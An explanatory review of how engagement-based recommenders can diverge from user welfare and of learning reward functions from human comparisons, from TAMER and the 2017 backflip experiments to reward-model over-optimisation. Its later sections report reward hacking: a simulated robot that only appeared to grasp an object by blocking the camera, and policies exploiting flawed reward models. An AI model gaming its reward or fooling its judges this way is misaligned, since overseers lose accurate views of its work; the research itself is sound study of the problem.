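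Clicks are also a flawed signal because misleading titles attract them. In 2012, YouTube moved from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, clicks fell at first, but retention (people continuing to return to the service) rose in the long run. Most large platforms now predict several kinds of engagement for each item, multiply each prediction by a weight and rank items by the total. Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds, including replies, reposts and lingering on a post for at least two minutes.

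### What counted as success

Researchers and companies have used two kinds of evidence to call a recommender successful. One is accuracy on withheld data, as in the Netflix Prize. The other is a live test, in which a company randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares their behavior.

The live tests leave little doubt that ranking by predicted engagement increases engagement. Cunningham and colleagues describe several tests in which platforms gave some users a chronological or nearly chronological feed. In 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the three months after the switch. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These tests don't fully isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the normal feed also contained rules about quality, but the direction of the effect is consistent across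 platforms.

How long a test runs can change its result. Facebook removed some quality rules, such as the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were slightly more active than the rest, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time fell 0.5% in three weeks but more than recovered within three months. Experiments used to decide whether to launch a feature typically run for one or two weeks, which would have favoured the worse content in both cases.

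Neither kind of evidence shows whether people were better off. The workshop's participants reported that changes in ranking seldom move measures such as satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. The effects may be small, or the experiments may be too short and noisy to find them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) cites studies that make the second explanation hard to dismiss. When researchers induced people to stop using social media, those people did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. If hours of use were a fair measure of benefit, quitting should have made them less happy.

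### How longer sessions can lower welfare

Kleinberg and colleagues use a model to show that this can happen even without the usual cause, which is that platforms want advertising money rather than happy users. The platform in their model aims only to make its users better off, but it fails because it infers what people want from what they do. They compare it to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

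Each user in the model has a reflective self and an impulsive self. Items arrive one at a time. After each one, there is a probability q that the reflective self still wants more, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items. Each of those is worth v on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the person could have been doing. There is also a probability p that an item tempts the impulsive self, in which case the user takes the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user continues for another p/(1 − p) items on average, gaining nothing from them and losing W each time. Therefore

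expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p),

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the first expression is negative, the reflective self expects a loss and the user stays away. In an example where W is 1, v is 2 and q is 0.9, only the moreishness increases.

| Moreishness (p) | Items wanted | Further items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
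| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 10 | 11.5 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

Engagement nearly doubles from the first row to the fourth, while welfare falls by nine tenths. A platform that measured only session length would see steady improvement until its users abruptly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with exactly zero welfare.

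If moreishness stays at zero and the content improves until the reflective self wants 19 items instead of 10, session length is again 19, but welfare is 19 instead of 1. No test that compares session lengths can tell these two cases apart, however many users it includes, as the fourth premise of the non-transfer argument predicts.

Moreish content can benefit users in the model. If tempting items are also somewhat more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + 0.4p, welfare rises from 10 at p = 0 to 11 at p = 0.5, then falls to 4.6 at p = 0.9. Session length rises from 10 to 11 to 19 over the same values of p. Over the first part of that range, a platform that pursues engagement also helps its users, but it needs information other than engagement to know when welfare has passed its peak.

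The model shows that higher engagement does not always mean higher welfare, but it does not show how often the two diverge. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. This could be wrong, since a person may sincerely claim to want fewer silly videos and still be better off for having watched them. Because the reflective self decides whether to visit at all, the model suggests that retention is a better signal of welfare than session length, since people who return must expect some benefit. But the user returns in both the first and fourth rows of the table, so retention shows only that the benefit is above zero, not how large it is.

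Asking people which options they want to be offered can reveal preferences that their choices among those options conceal. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) studies an economic model in which people first choose a menu, knowing that they will be tempted later, and then pick from it. What they wanted beforehand can be worked out from comparisons between menus, provided that they foresee their own temptation, but not from their picks alone. For example, someone who prefers a feed without a certain kind of video to the same feed with it reveals a wish to avoid those videos that their viewing history would not show.

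### What Twitter showed people and what they said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the gap on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension hid each person's feed from view while it collected the first ten posts Twitter's ranking would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person about every post, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

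Comparing against the chronological set controls for whom people choose to follow. If someone follows angry accounts, both sets will contain angry posts, so any remaining difference comes from the ranking. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

Effects in the study are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much the answers vary among chronological posts. Readers judged that the ranked posts expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the opposing political side (0.24 SD) than chronological posts. The ranked posts also left people with a worse opinion of that side (−0.17 SD). The language model GPT-4 labelled the posts' content similarly.

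When asked what they wanted, people in the audit rated ranked posts slightly higher than chronological ones, by 0.06 SD. But they rated ranked political posts lower than chronological ones, by 0.18 SD, and anger was by far the emotion that ranking amplified most in those posts. The audit therefore does not support the general claim that engagement ranking gives people what they don't want. The overall gain is small, though, for a system that substantially increased the time people spent on Twitter in the company's own tests.

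Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the roughly twenty posts that each participant had judged and kept the ten they most wanted. These were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. Almost all of the reduction came from removing posts by the other political side and hostility aimed at the participant's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The re-ranking used only about twenty posts per participant, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so it cannot show what a full feed built this way would contain. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users at large, and they rated every post instead of scrolling past some.

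A later study compares feeds with people's values instead of their opinions of single posts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) how much they cared about each of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model then labeled the values that posts expressed. Posts from the accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well (an average rank correlation of 0.30). But among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote values that correlated negatively with people's own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

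Replies may explain part of this. The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People reply to posts to disagree with them. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, while another has a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. At that weight the first scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235 and the second 0.04 + 0.27 = 0.31, so the second ranks higher even though it is less likely to be liked. Epstein and colleagues call this mechanism untested. Their labelled record of personal engagement had 961 events from 149 people, and replies made up under 7% of engagement.

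The finding is in tension with advice from the platforms. Platform staff at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe thought that engagement that takes effort, such as a long comment, was especially valuable for retention. A signal may well predict that people will come back but still misrepresent what they care about.

The Twitter evidence concerns politics on one platform, but there is related evidence from news. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults who use social media to arrange their own news feeds, then compared these with the feed that would maximise engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. Unlike in the Twitter re-ranking, giving people what they asked for did not reduce the amount of opposing political content, and participants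 said they wanted diverse views. Whether stated preferences narrow a feed may therefore depend on the content available and on how researchers ask people what they want.

Economists have long had reasons to trust behaviour over statements. People may give the answer that sounds respectable, and what they say is often a poor predictor of what they do. These studies can't rule out these problems, but they establish that statements and behaviour differ in a consistent direction on some kinds of content, so a system trained on either one alone will leave something out.

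### Ranking by what people say

Platforms can respond by collecting other feedback, and the simplest way is to offer a control, such as a button for seeing less of something. Feedback from controls correlates well with surveys and measures of quality, but Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use the controls. Setting up a feed by hand has not clearly worked either. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 33% of participants who specified their preferences through a structured manual process preferred the resulting feed, 28% preferred the baseline, and the rest had no preference. Results were better for another group, who were interviewed about what they wanted. Of these, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview, though 29% still preferred the baseline.

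Another approach is to infer satisfaction from the mix of signals in the log. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) cite laboratory studies of news reading and music listening in which people disliked half of what they clicked on. Their method trains a model to guess from a user's reaction which item the user had just seen, without fixing in advance what a click means. Indifferent users react in much the same way to everything, so the method treats a reaction as a sign of strong feeling if it makes the item shown more than twice as likely as it was before.

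However, strong feeling can be delight or disgust, and the log alone doesn't show which. A version of the method that ignored this difference raised dislikes by about 34% on data from a large image recommender. A second version used the dislike button to identify some of the bad reactions. Compared with the company's hand-built reward, clicks were about 7% higher, likes 3% higher and dislikes 7% higher, but the margin of error for each included no change. The second version therefore roughly matched the hand-built reward, which is useful but isn't evidence that users were happier. Milli reports a similar approach on Twitter, which uses requests not to see a post as the reference for interpreting every other signal. She tested it on millions of users, but her assessment of how well it captured value was qualitative. Both methods need at least one signal whose meaning people have made explicit.

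Surveys supply such a signal on a larger scale. A platform shows a question about a single item to a random sample of users, then trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Random sampling matters because a small minority of users produces most clicks and most uses of controls. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop ranked partly by surveys. But answers are scarce and hard to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation.

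Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the largest recent test. Facebook asked random viewers of its short videos to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matched their interests. When its earlier rules for identifying people's interests predicted a match, they were right only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. Facebook then added the model's prediction to the many inputs it uses to rank videos. In a live test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

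The company reported these figures itself and does not state how long the test lasted. The better survey ratings show that the ranking moved in the intended direction, but they are less impressive than they look because the company had trained the model on that same question. The rise in engagement is more informative about trade-offs, since it means the company could give modest weight to what people said interested them without losing engagement.

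Another group at the company, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, asked viewers in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen (*Retentive Relevance*, 2026). A model using 28 days of a person's behaviour predicted whether they would return the next day with 78% accuracy, and adding their answer raised this to 83%. In a 14-day live test of ranking posts by predicted answers, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large. Reports of bad content fell by 1.4%, and use of the "not interested" button fell by 2.6%.

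Bakhshi and colleagues also asked viewers whether the video had been worth their time, which comes closer to measuring welfare. The answers did not improve the prediction of whether viewers would return the next day. A company that selects survey questions by how well they predict retention would therefore keep the question about returning and drop the one about time well spent. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not establish longer-run value to users. Establishing that would take a comparison over months, with a measure of benefit that the company had not used to train the ranking.

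## How simulated robots were taught by comparing video clips

Clicks and watch time are by-products of people pursuing their own ends. Researchers in robotics and game playing collected feedback more deliberately, by asking people to watch a machine and judge what it did. Their best-known result, the simulated backflip of 2017, built on about a decade of smaller experiments.

### Button presses and rankings

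*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) described TAMER, a system that let a person train a program by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program learned to predict how much approval each action would earn in each situation, then took the action with the highest prediction. It did not plan ahead, because the trainer was supposed to consider an action's later effects before pressing a key.

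Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines per game. The strongest automatic methods learned nothing in their first 500 games, though they eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach the program anything more.

Another nineteen people trained it on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to build enough speed to climb out. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to respond to a single action. Knox and Stone therefore assumed that each key press was a response to something that had happened 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, and spread the credit evenly over that interval. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as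 the other fifteen.

Both versions used a linear model, which multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds the results. The researchers had to choose the measurements. They suspected that trainers raise their standards as a program improves, so the same behaviour earns less approval later, but they did not test this.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced approval with ranking. They had swarms of robots in mind, where an expert can neither write a reward function for an individual robot nor demonstrate what it should do. Their program showed the expert one complete run at a time, and the expert decided whether it was better than the best run so far. The program grouped the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, described each run by the fraction of time it spent in each cluster, and learned a weight for each cluster from the rankings. With weights of 2 and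 −1 for two clusters, a run that spent 30% of its time in the first and 70% in the second would score 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. Describing runs this way needed no expert knowledge, but it ignored the order of events.

Akrour and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which a higher dose shrinks the tumour but poisons the patient. After about 15 rankings, it performed as well as a method that had started with an expert demonstration. However, no person ranked the runs. In the cancer task, a fixed rule preferred whichever run ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. This rule fixed in advance how much toxicity a smaller tumour was worth, perhaps the hardest question for a real patient and doctor. *Programming by Feedback* (2014), by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, extended this work with a method that accounted for users' mistakes.

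Because watching whole runs takes time, *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) proposed asking a person to compare two short clips that begin from the same state. The program chose its questions by looking for situations in which two plausible policies would behave differently. On Mountain Car, random selection needed more than 500 questions to match the results of 50 chosen by the better of the paper's two selection methods. The gain was small for balancing a bicycle and for swinging a jointed robot into a handstand, two of the other three test problems.

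An automated expert answered these questions too. It already knew a good policy, preferred whichever clip was closer to that policy, and made random errors of the kind that the learner's model assumed. The four problems had only two to four state variables each, such as the car's position and speed. The inference worked when its assumptions held, but the experiments did not test whether real people's answers would fit those assumptions.

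### One-second clips and three reward models

Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips but no longer required both to start from the same state. They also replaced the linear models with neural networks and used human judges. Their policies controlled simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving) or played Atari video games from the screen images.

Each clip lasted one to two seconds. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then typically took three to five seconds per comparison. At that speed, 700 comparisons take between 35 minutes and an hour. The researchers had found single frames inefficient because judges needed time just to understand the situation. Longer clips were more informative, but beyond a certain length, judging time rose in proportion to clip length. The researchers therefore aimed for the shortest clips for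 which this was true.

The contractors' instructions left little room for personal taste. For a simulated robot called Hopper, the first priority was for its centre to move to the right, and height broke ties. Before judging an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes. They were also told to consider only what happened in the clip, not how many lives a player had left or which level it had reached. With TAMER, the trainer had to think about an action's consequences. Here, the reinforcement-learning algorithm searched for actions that led to high predicted reward later, so the contractors only had to recognise good events.

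The reward was the average output of an ensemble of three reward models. Each was trained on a different random resample of the comparisons, so their predictions tended to be similar where data was plentiful and to differ where it was scarce. To choose the next comparisons, the program drew about ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which the three predictions varied most. Suppose the models give the first clip of one pair a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, and the first clip of another pair a 50% chance each time. Both average 50%, but the program would choose the first pair. All three models already predict an even chance for the second, so another answer about it would probably change little.

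All three models also allowed for one answer in ten being random, and therefore for about one in twenty being wrong.

The researchers removed other clues about the goal. They blacked out the score in the Atari games and stopped telling the program when it had lost a life. In the standard robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad. They replaced this ending with a penalty that the program had to learn about from the comparisons.

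### Results on robots and games

The researchers first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the program and used only to measure its performance. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons produced policies nearly as good as those trained on the true reward, but training was less stable. Each human-feedback result came from a single run, while the other results were averages of five, and one of the authors judged the clips for two of the eight tasks.

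Christiano and colleagues also tested synthetic feedback, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, possibly because the learned reward was also high for behaviour that usually comes just before success, which makes success easier to find. In the task with a four-legged robot, human feedback clearly beat synthetic feedback, apparently because the instructions asked judges to prefer robots that were standing upright.

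The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match or nearly match training on the true reward. On Space Invaders and Breakout, policies trained on synthetic feedback improved a lot but never reached that level. Human feedback usually did about as well as synthetic feedback or slightly worse. On Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, the policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the true reward. A car that explores at random seldom overtakes anyone, so the score offered little guidance at first, whereas the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

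These tasks all had reward functions. Christiano and colleagues next tried three behaviours that had none, and judged the clips themselves. With 900 comparisons in under an hour, Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. With 800 comparisons, a two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg. With about 1,300, an Enduro driver learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it.

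OpenAI's blog post about the same work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), reports that the robot had about 70 hours of simulated experience during the backflip training. If each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, as in the earlier robot tasks, the 900 pairs contain 45 minutes of footage, or about 1% of that experience.

The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, a short formula that multiplied backward roll by a factor that increased with height and two other measurements. The robot trained on it did flip, so a backflip could be specified by hand, but it flipped much less elegantly than the robot trained on human feedback. Human feedback also took less of people's time. The researchers judged elegance by eye and offered videos as evidence, with no success rate or independent judges.

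### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues tested what each part of the method contributed by removing the parts one at a time and repeating the training with synthetic feedback. Choosing questions by disagreement was unreliable, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. On the robot tasks, comparing clips was much more efficient than comparing single frames. Another variant trained the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of on comparisons. This worked much worse for robots, whose rewards vary widely in size, but neither version was consistently better on Atari.

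The most important result was that the program often performed badly when it received all its comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly.

An untrained player misses the ball constantly and rarely scores, so clips from the start of training show many lost points and few won. A reward model fitted to these clips can learn to penalize misses without learning to reward scoring. The player can then do very well under that model by keeping a rally going forever, since it never misses. With feedback throughout training, the judge would have compared such rallies with clips in which the player scored, and preferred the clips with scoring.

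This comes close to a controlled test of the coverage condition. The judge was a program with access to the true reward, so human error, disagreement and poor understanding can't explain the failure. The program also judged about as many comparisons as usual, but they covered different behaviours. The result supports the premise that the method depends on coverage, at least when a policy starts untrained. It also shows that coverage can be restored in a game by continuing to ask for comparisons as the behaviour changes.

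### The robot that seemed to hold its object

The failure that OpenAI described in its post had a different cause. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged it from a camera view. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The judges approved, and training reinforced the behavior.

Here the feedback included the relevant behaviour, but the judges couldn't see what was happening because a flat image gives little information about depth. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake, as the non-transfer argument predicts when judges can't assess outcomes. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

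Some of the robot's movements happened to look like grasping, so they earned reward, and training made them more common. This did not require the robot to understand that it was being watched or to intend any deception. The post gives this as a single example and does not report how often it occurred. The problem was easy to fix because someone noticed it and knew what visual information was missing.

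### Reward models that stop learning

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended the work to nine games, including three in which a player can wander for a long time without scoring. Comparisons alone produced no progress on two of these, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. An untrained player almost never earns a point, so in most pairs nothing good happens in either clip, and the judge has no reason to prefer either one.

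To address this, the researchers started with demonstrations by an expert game tester. The policy first imitated the expert, then improved using up to 6,800 comparisons. Some runs also used synthetic feedback, which consisted of extra comparisons made by assuming that any clip of the expert was better than one of the early policy. The table gives average scores for those runs, next to the expert's scores and those of a similar program trained on the game's own score.

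| Game | Expert's demonstrations | Trained on comparisons | Trained on the game's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
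| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Training on comparisons gave a lower score than training on the game's score in seven of nine games, although the comparisons covered less than 1% of the program's experience. Still, the games had fixed rules and the judge never erred, so meeting the conditions for a closed task did not guarantee a good result. One difficulty is that a comparison does not record the size of a difference. If a clip worth 10 points loses to another clip, the record is the same whether the winner is worth 11 points or 100. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the comparisons did not capture how much more valuable it was to collect divers and bring them to the surface than to shoot enemies, and the policy never learned to resurface.

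Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward models from their most successful runs and used them to train new policies from scratch. Although the reward models were complete from the start, the new policies did not do significantly better than the originals in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training continued, the predicted reward rose while the actual score collapsed, a clear case of over-optimisation.

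The frozen models had been trained on thousands of comparisons, including many from a competent player, so their failure shows that comparisons covering one policy's behavior during training may not be enough to train another. The researchers suggest that timing was part of the problem. The models were accurate over long stretches of play but imprecise from moment to moment, and a policy could exploit that. For example, if a model assigns reward slightly before the player picks up an object, the policy might earn more reward by lingering at that point than by picking the object up.

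When the reward model kept learning, the exploits did not last. A policy that found a loophole used it often, so clips of the exploit soon appeared in the comparisons, and the judge rated them poorly. Performance sometimes fell for a while first, especially when the feedback contained errors. Continued learning therefore corrects exploits after they occur, which is harmless in an Atari game. These experiments cover only a small part of the more general question of how reward models behave outside their training data.

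Ibarz and colleagues also compared human judges with synthetic ones. People made mistakes in 5 to 10% of comparisons, which did little harm except in Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors also sometimes judged clips by a different goal from the game's. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so letting the ball go was sometimes a good strategy because it led to an easy hit after the restart.

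The contractors also favoured clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, although they had been told to judge only the visible outcome. The policies then got stuck repeating fruitless movements that looked like exploration. The contractors were trying to help by rewarding steps towards the goal, as a TAMER trainer would. But this program was designed to maximise its total predicted reward over time, and repeating a rewarded step can earn more than finishing.

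### The backflip and the four conditions

The backflip met the coverage condition because the researchers kept judging new attempts as the robot improved. The robot also stayed in one simulated environment, with the same body and physics. Nobody tested the trained policy on a slope or with a heavier leg, so the result doesn't show how it would perform under such changes.

A video clip of a simulated backflip shows everything that makes it better or worse, because the goal is only how it looks and there are no real motors or floor to damage. The standard robot tasks originally had reward functions that penalised large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints), but Christiano and colleagues removed these penalties because a judge cannot see torque in a video. That was a sensible way to test whether comparisons could recover a visible goal, but an engineer would want such a penalty for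 a physical robot, and judges could not have conveyed it by comparing clips.

People can assess a backflip from a second or two of video, which shows whether the robot is rotating backwards or has landed on its foot. The robot's state a minute later hardly matters. People could not properly assess the grasping robot because of the camera view, even though picking something up sounds no harder to judge than a backflip. The name of a task is therefore a poor guide to whether people can assess it.

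The backflip experiment met the condition of settled preferences because the researchers who chose the goal also judged the clips. They spent less than an hour judging, which left little time for their idea of a backflip to change, and a hopping robot had no obvious way to change it. For the standard tasks, the written priorities and tie-breakers also settled preferences by telling every contractor what to prefer. Those experiments tested whether a network could learn an agreed goal from comparisons.

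The backflip therefore fits the sceptic's first premise, that the famous successes came from closed tasks. But two of the conditions held partly because the researchers had arranged them. In Pong, feedback throughout training supplied coverage that a single early batch lacked, and for the grasping robot, white lines made a hidden outcome visible. Someone who doubts the non-transfer argument can reasonably ask why designers could not do the same for harder tasks. The researchers could recognise both failures themselves, though, from the score in Pong and from a closer look at the robot.

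### What the researchers hoped for

The central claim of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper was that learning from human preferences could scale economically to the best reinforcement learning of the time. They presented their results as the first evidence of this. They estimated that training on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so reducing human effort further would bring limited benefit. The experiments support the central claim well for games and simulated robots.

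The researchers described the work as a step towards practical uses in complex real-world tasks, and wanted powerful systems to serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals". OpenAI placed it within research on safe AI, arguing that a slightly wrong hand-written goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. The experiments tested none of this directly, since they taught simple behaviours such as a backflip.

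OpenAI warned in the same post that the method is only as good as the judge's sense of what looks correct, and gave the grasping robot as an example. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues concluded that keeping a person in the training loop was effective at preventing agents from exploiting reward models, but they limited this conclusion to Atari games.

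## What a reward model does outside the data it was trained on

The frozen reward models of Ibarz and colleagues failed when new policies behaved in ways that the comparisons had covered poorly. This is an example of distribution shift, where the data a model handles in use differs from the data it learned from. Training a policy on a reward model always causes some distribution shift, because the purpose of training is to change the policy's behaviour.

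### Why rare errors matter

Rare errors hardly affect the test score of a system that only makes predictions. But if a system chooses the action with the highest predicted score, a rare error that overrates an action can make the system choose it.

Suppose a system has many possible actions, each worth between 0 and 10 points. The reward model scores all of them correctly except one, a worthless action that it scores at 100. That action makes up 0.1% of the data, so the average error is only 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 points. But a policy trained to maximise the score will pick the worthless action every time. It earns 0 points when it could have earned 10, and the reward model's average error on the actions the policy picks is 100 points.

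An ordinary test on random pairs of actions from the same data would probably not reveal the problem, because only about 0.2% of the pairs would include the overrated action and the reward model would still predict at least 99.8% of the comparisons correctly. Underrating an action does less damage. If the model underrated the best action by 100 points, the policy would choose the second best, which might be worth 9.9.

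### What a low error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of this result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure failure by regret, the true reward a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. If the data gives every possible behaviour some probability, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But no single level of error is low enough for all data, because a bad behaviour can be so rare in the data that a large mistake about it hardly affects the average.

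In the example, the reward model can rank the worthless action above the best one only if its errors on those two actions add up to at least 10 points. If every action makes up at least 0.1% of the data, those errors add at least 0.01 to the average error, so an average below 0.01 rules out the mistake. If the rarest action makes up one part in a million, this threshold falls to 0.00001.

The theorem assumes that a true reward function exists and that training finds an optimal policy for the learned one. It is a worst-case result, so it shows that some low-error reward model leads to high regret, not that a typical one does.

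Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a formula for how much the error can grow:

average error under the policy ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training data).

The coverage coefficient C measures how far the policy has moved from the data. It is calculated by dividing the policy's probability of each behaviour by that behaviour's probability in the data, squaring the ratios, averaging them over the data and taking the square root. In the example, the ratio is 1,000 for the overrated action and zero for everything else, so C is √(0.001 × 1,000²), or about 31.6. The mean squared error is 0.001 × 100² = 10, and its square root is about 3.16. Multiplying this by C gives 100, which is exactly the reward model's error on the action the policy takes.

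The formula applies only if the policy never does anything that had zero probability in the data. It also uses the error relative to the true reward, which developers normally can't observe from comparisons. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in answers. A chat assistant's conversations can therefore fall outside the reward model's training data because training changed how the assistant writes or because users ask about something new.

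*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly concludes that a good test of a reward model should give extra weight to errors on answers that the model scores highly. Ordinary average error gives most weight to the answers that the starting policy produces often, but training makes the policy produce high-scoring answers more often.

### Measuring over-optimisation

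In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how real quality changes as a policy trains on an imperfect reward model. Measuring quality at many points would have taken a great many human judgements, so they replaced people with a reward model of six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

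The gold model both judged the answers and defined success, so the experiment had no misjudged answers, disagreement between judges or changes in preference. This made it a fairly clean test of how reward models fail when the other three conditions for a closed task hold.

Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxies with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n, in which the policy generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. They measured how far each method moved the policy from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. The table gives the curves they fitted and the peaks, found by setting the slope to zero. The constants a and b differ between the two methods.

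| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Distance at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain returns to zero | a/b | exp(a/b) |

For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 would reduce the gain to about 0.66, even though the proxy would give the chosen answer a higher score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails for very small changes, because its slope at zero is infinite.

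If the proxy score were just the gold score plus random noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores could still raise the gold score. For example, if the gold score and the noise are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an answer 4 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 2 points above average on the gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore expect most of the decline in the gold score to come from answers outside the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy trained on data where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length when answers are already too long.

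When trained on the same data, larger proxies had a smaller b, so over-optimisation was less severe. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not make over-optimisation worse, though the researchers tried only two sizes. They warned that their curves might not hold for future systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

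### What later experiments added

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and similar methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measuring quality by GPT-4's preferences. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods' results, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

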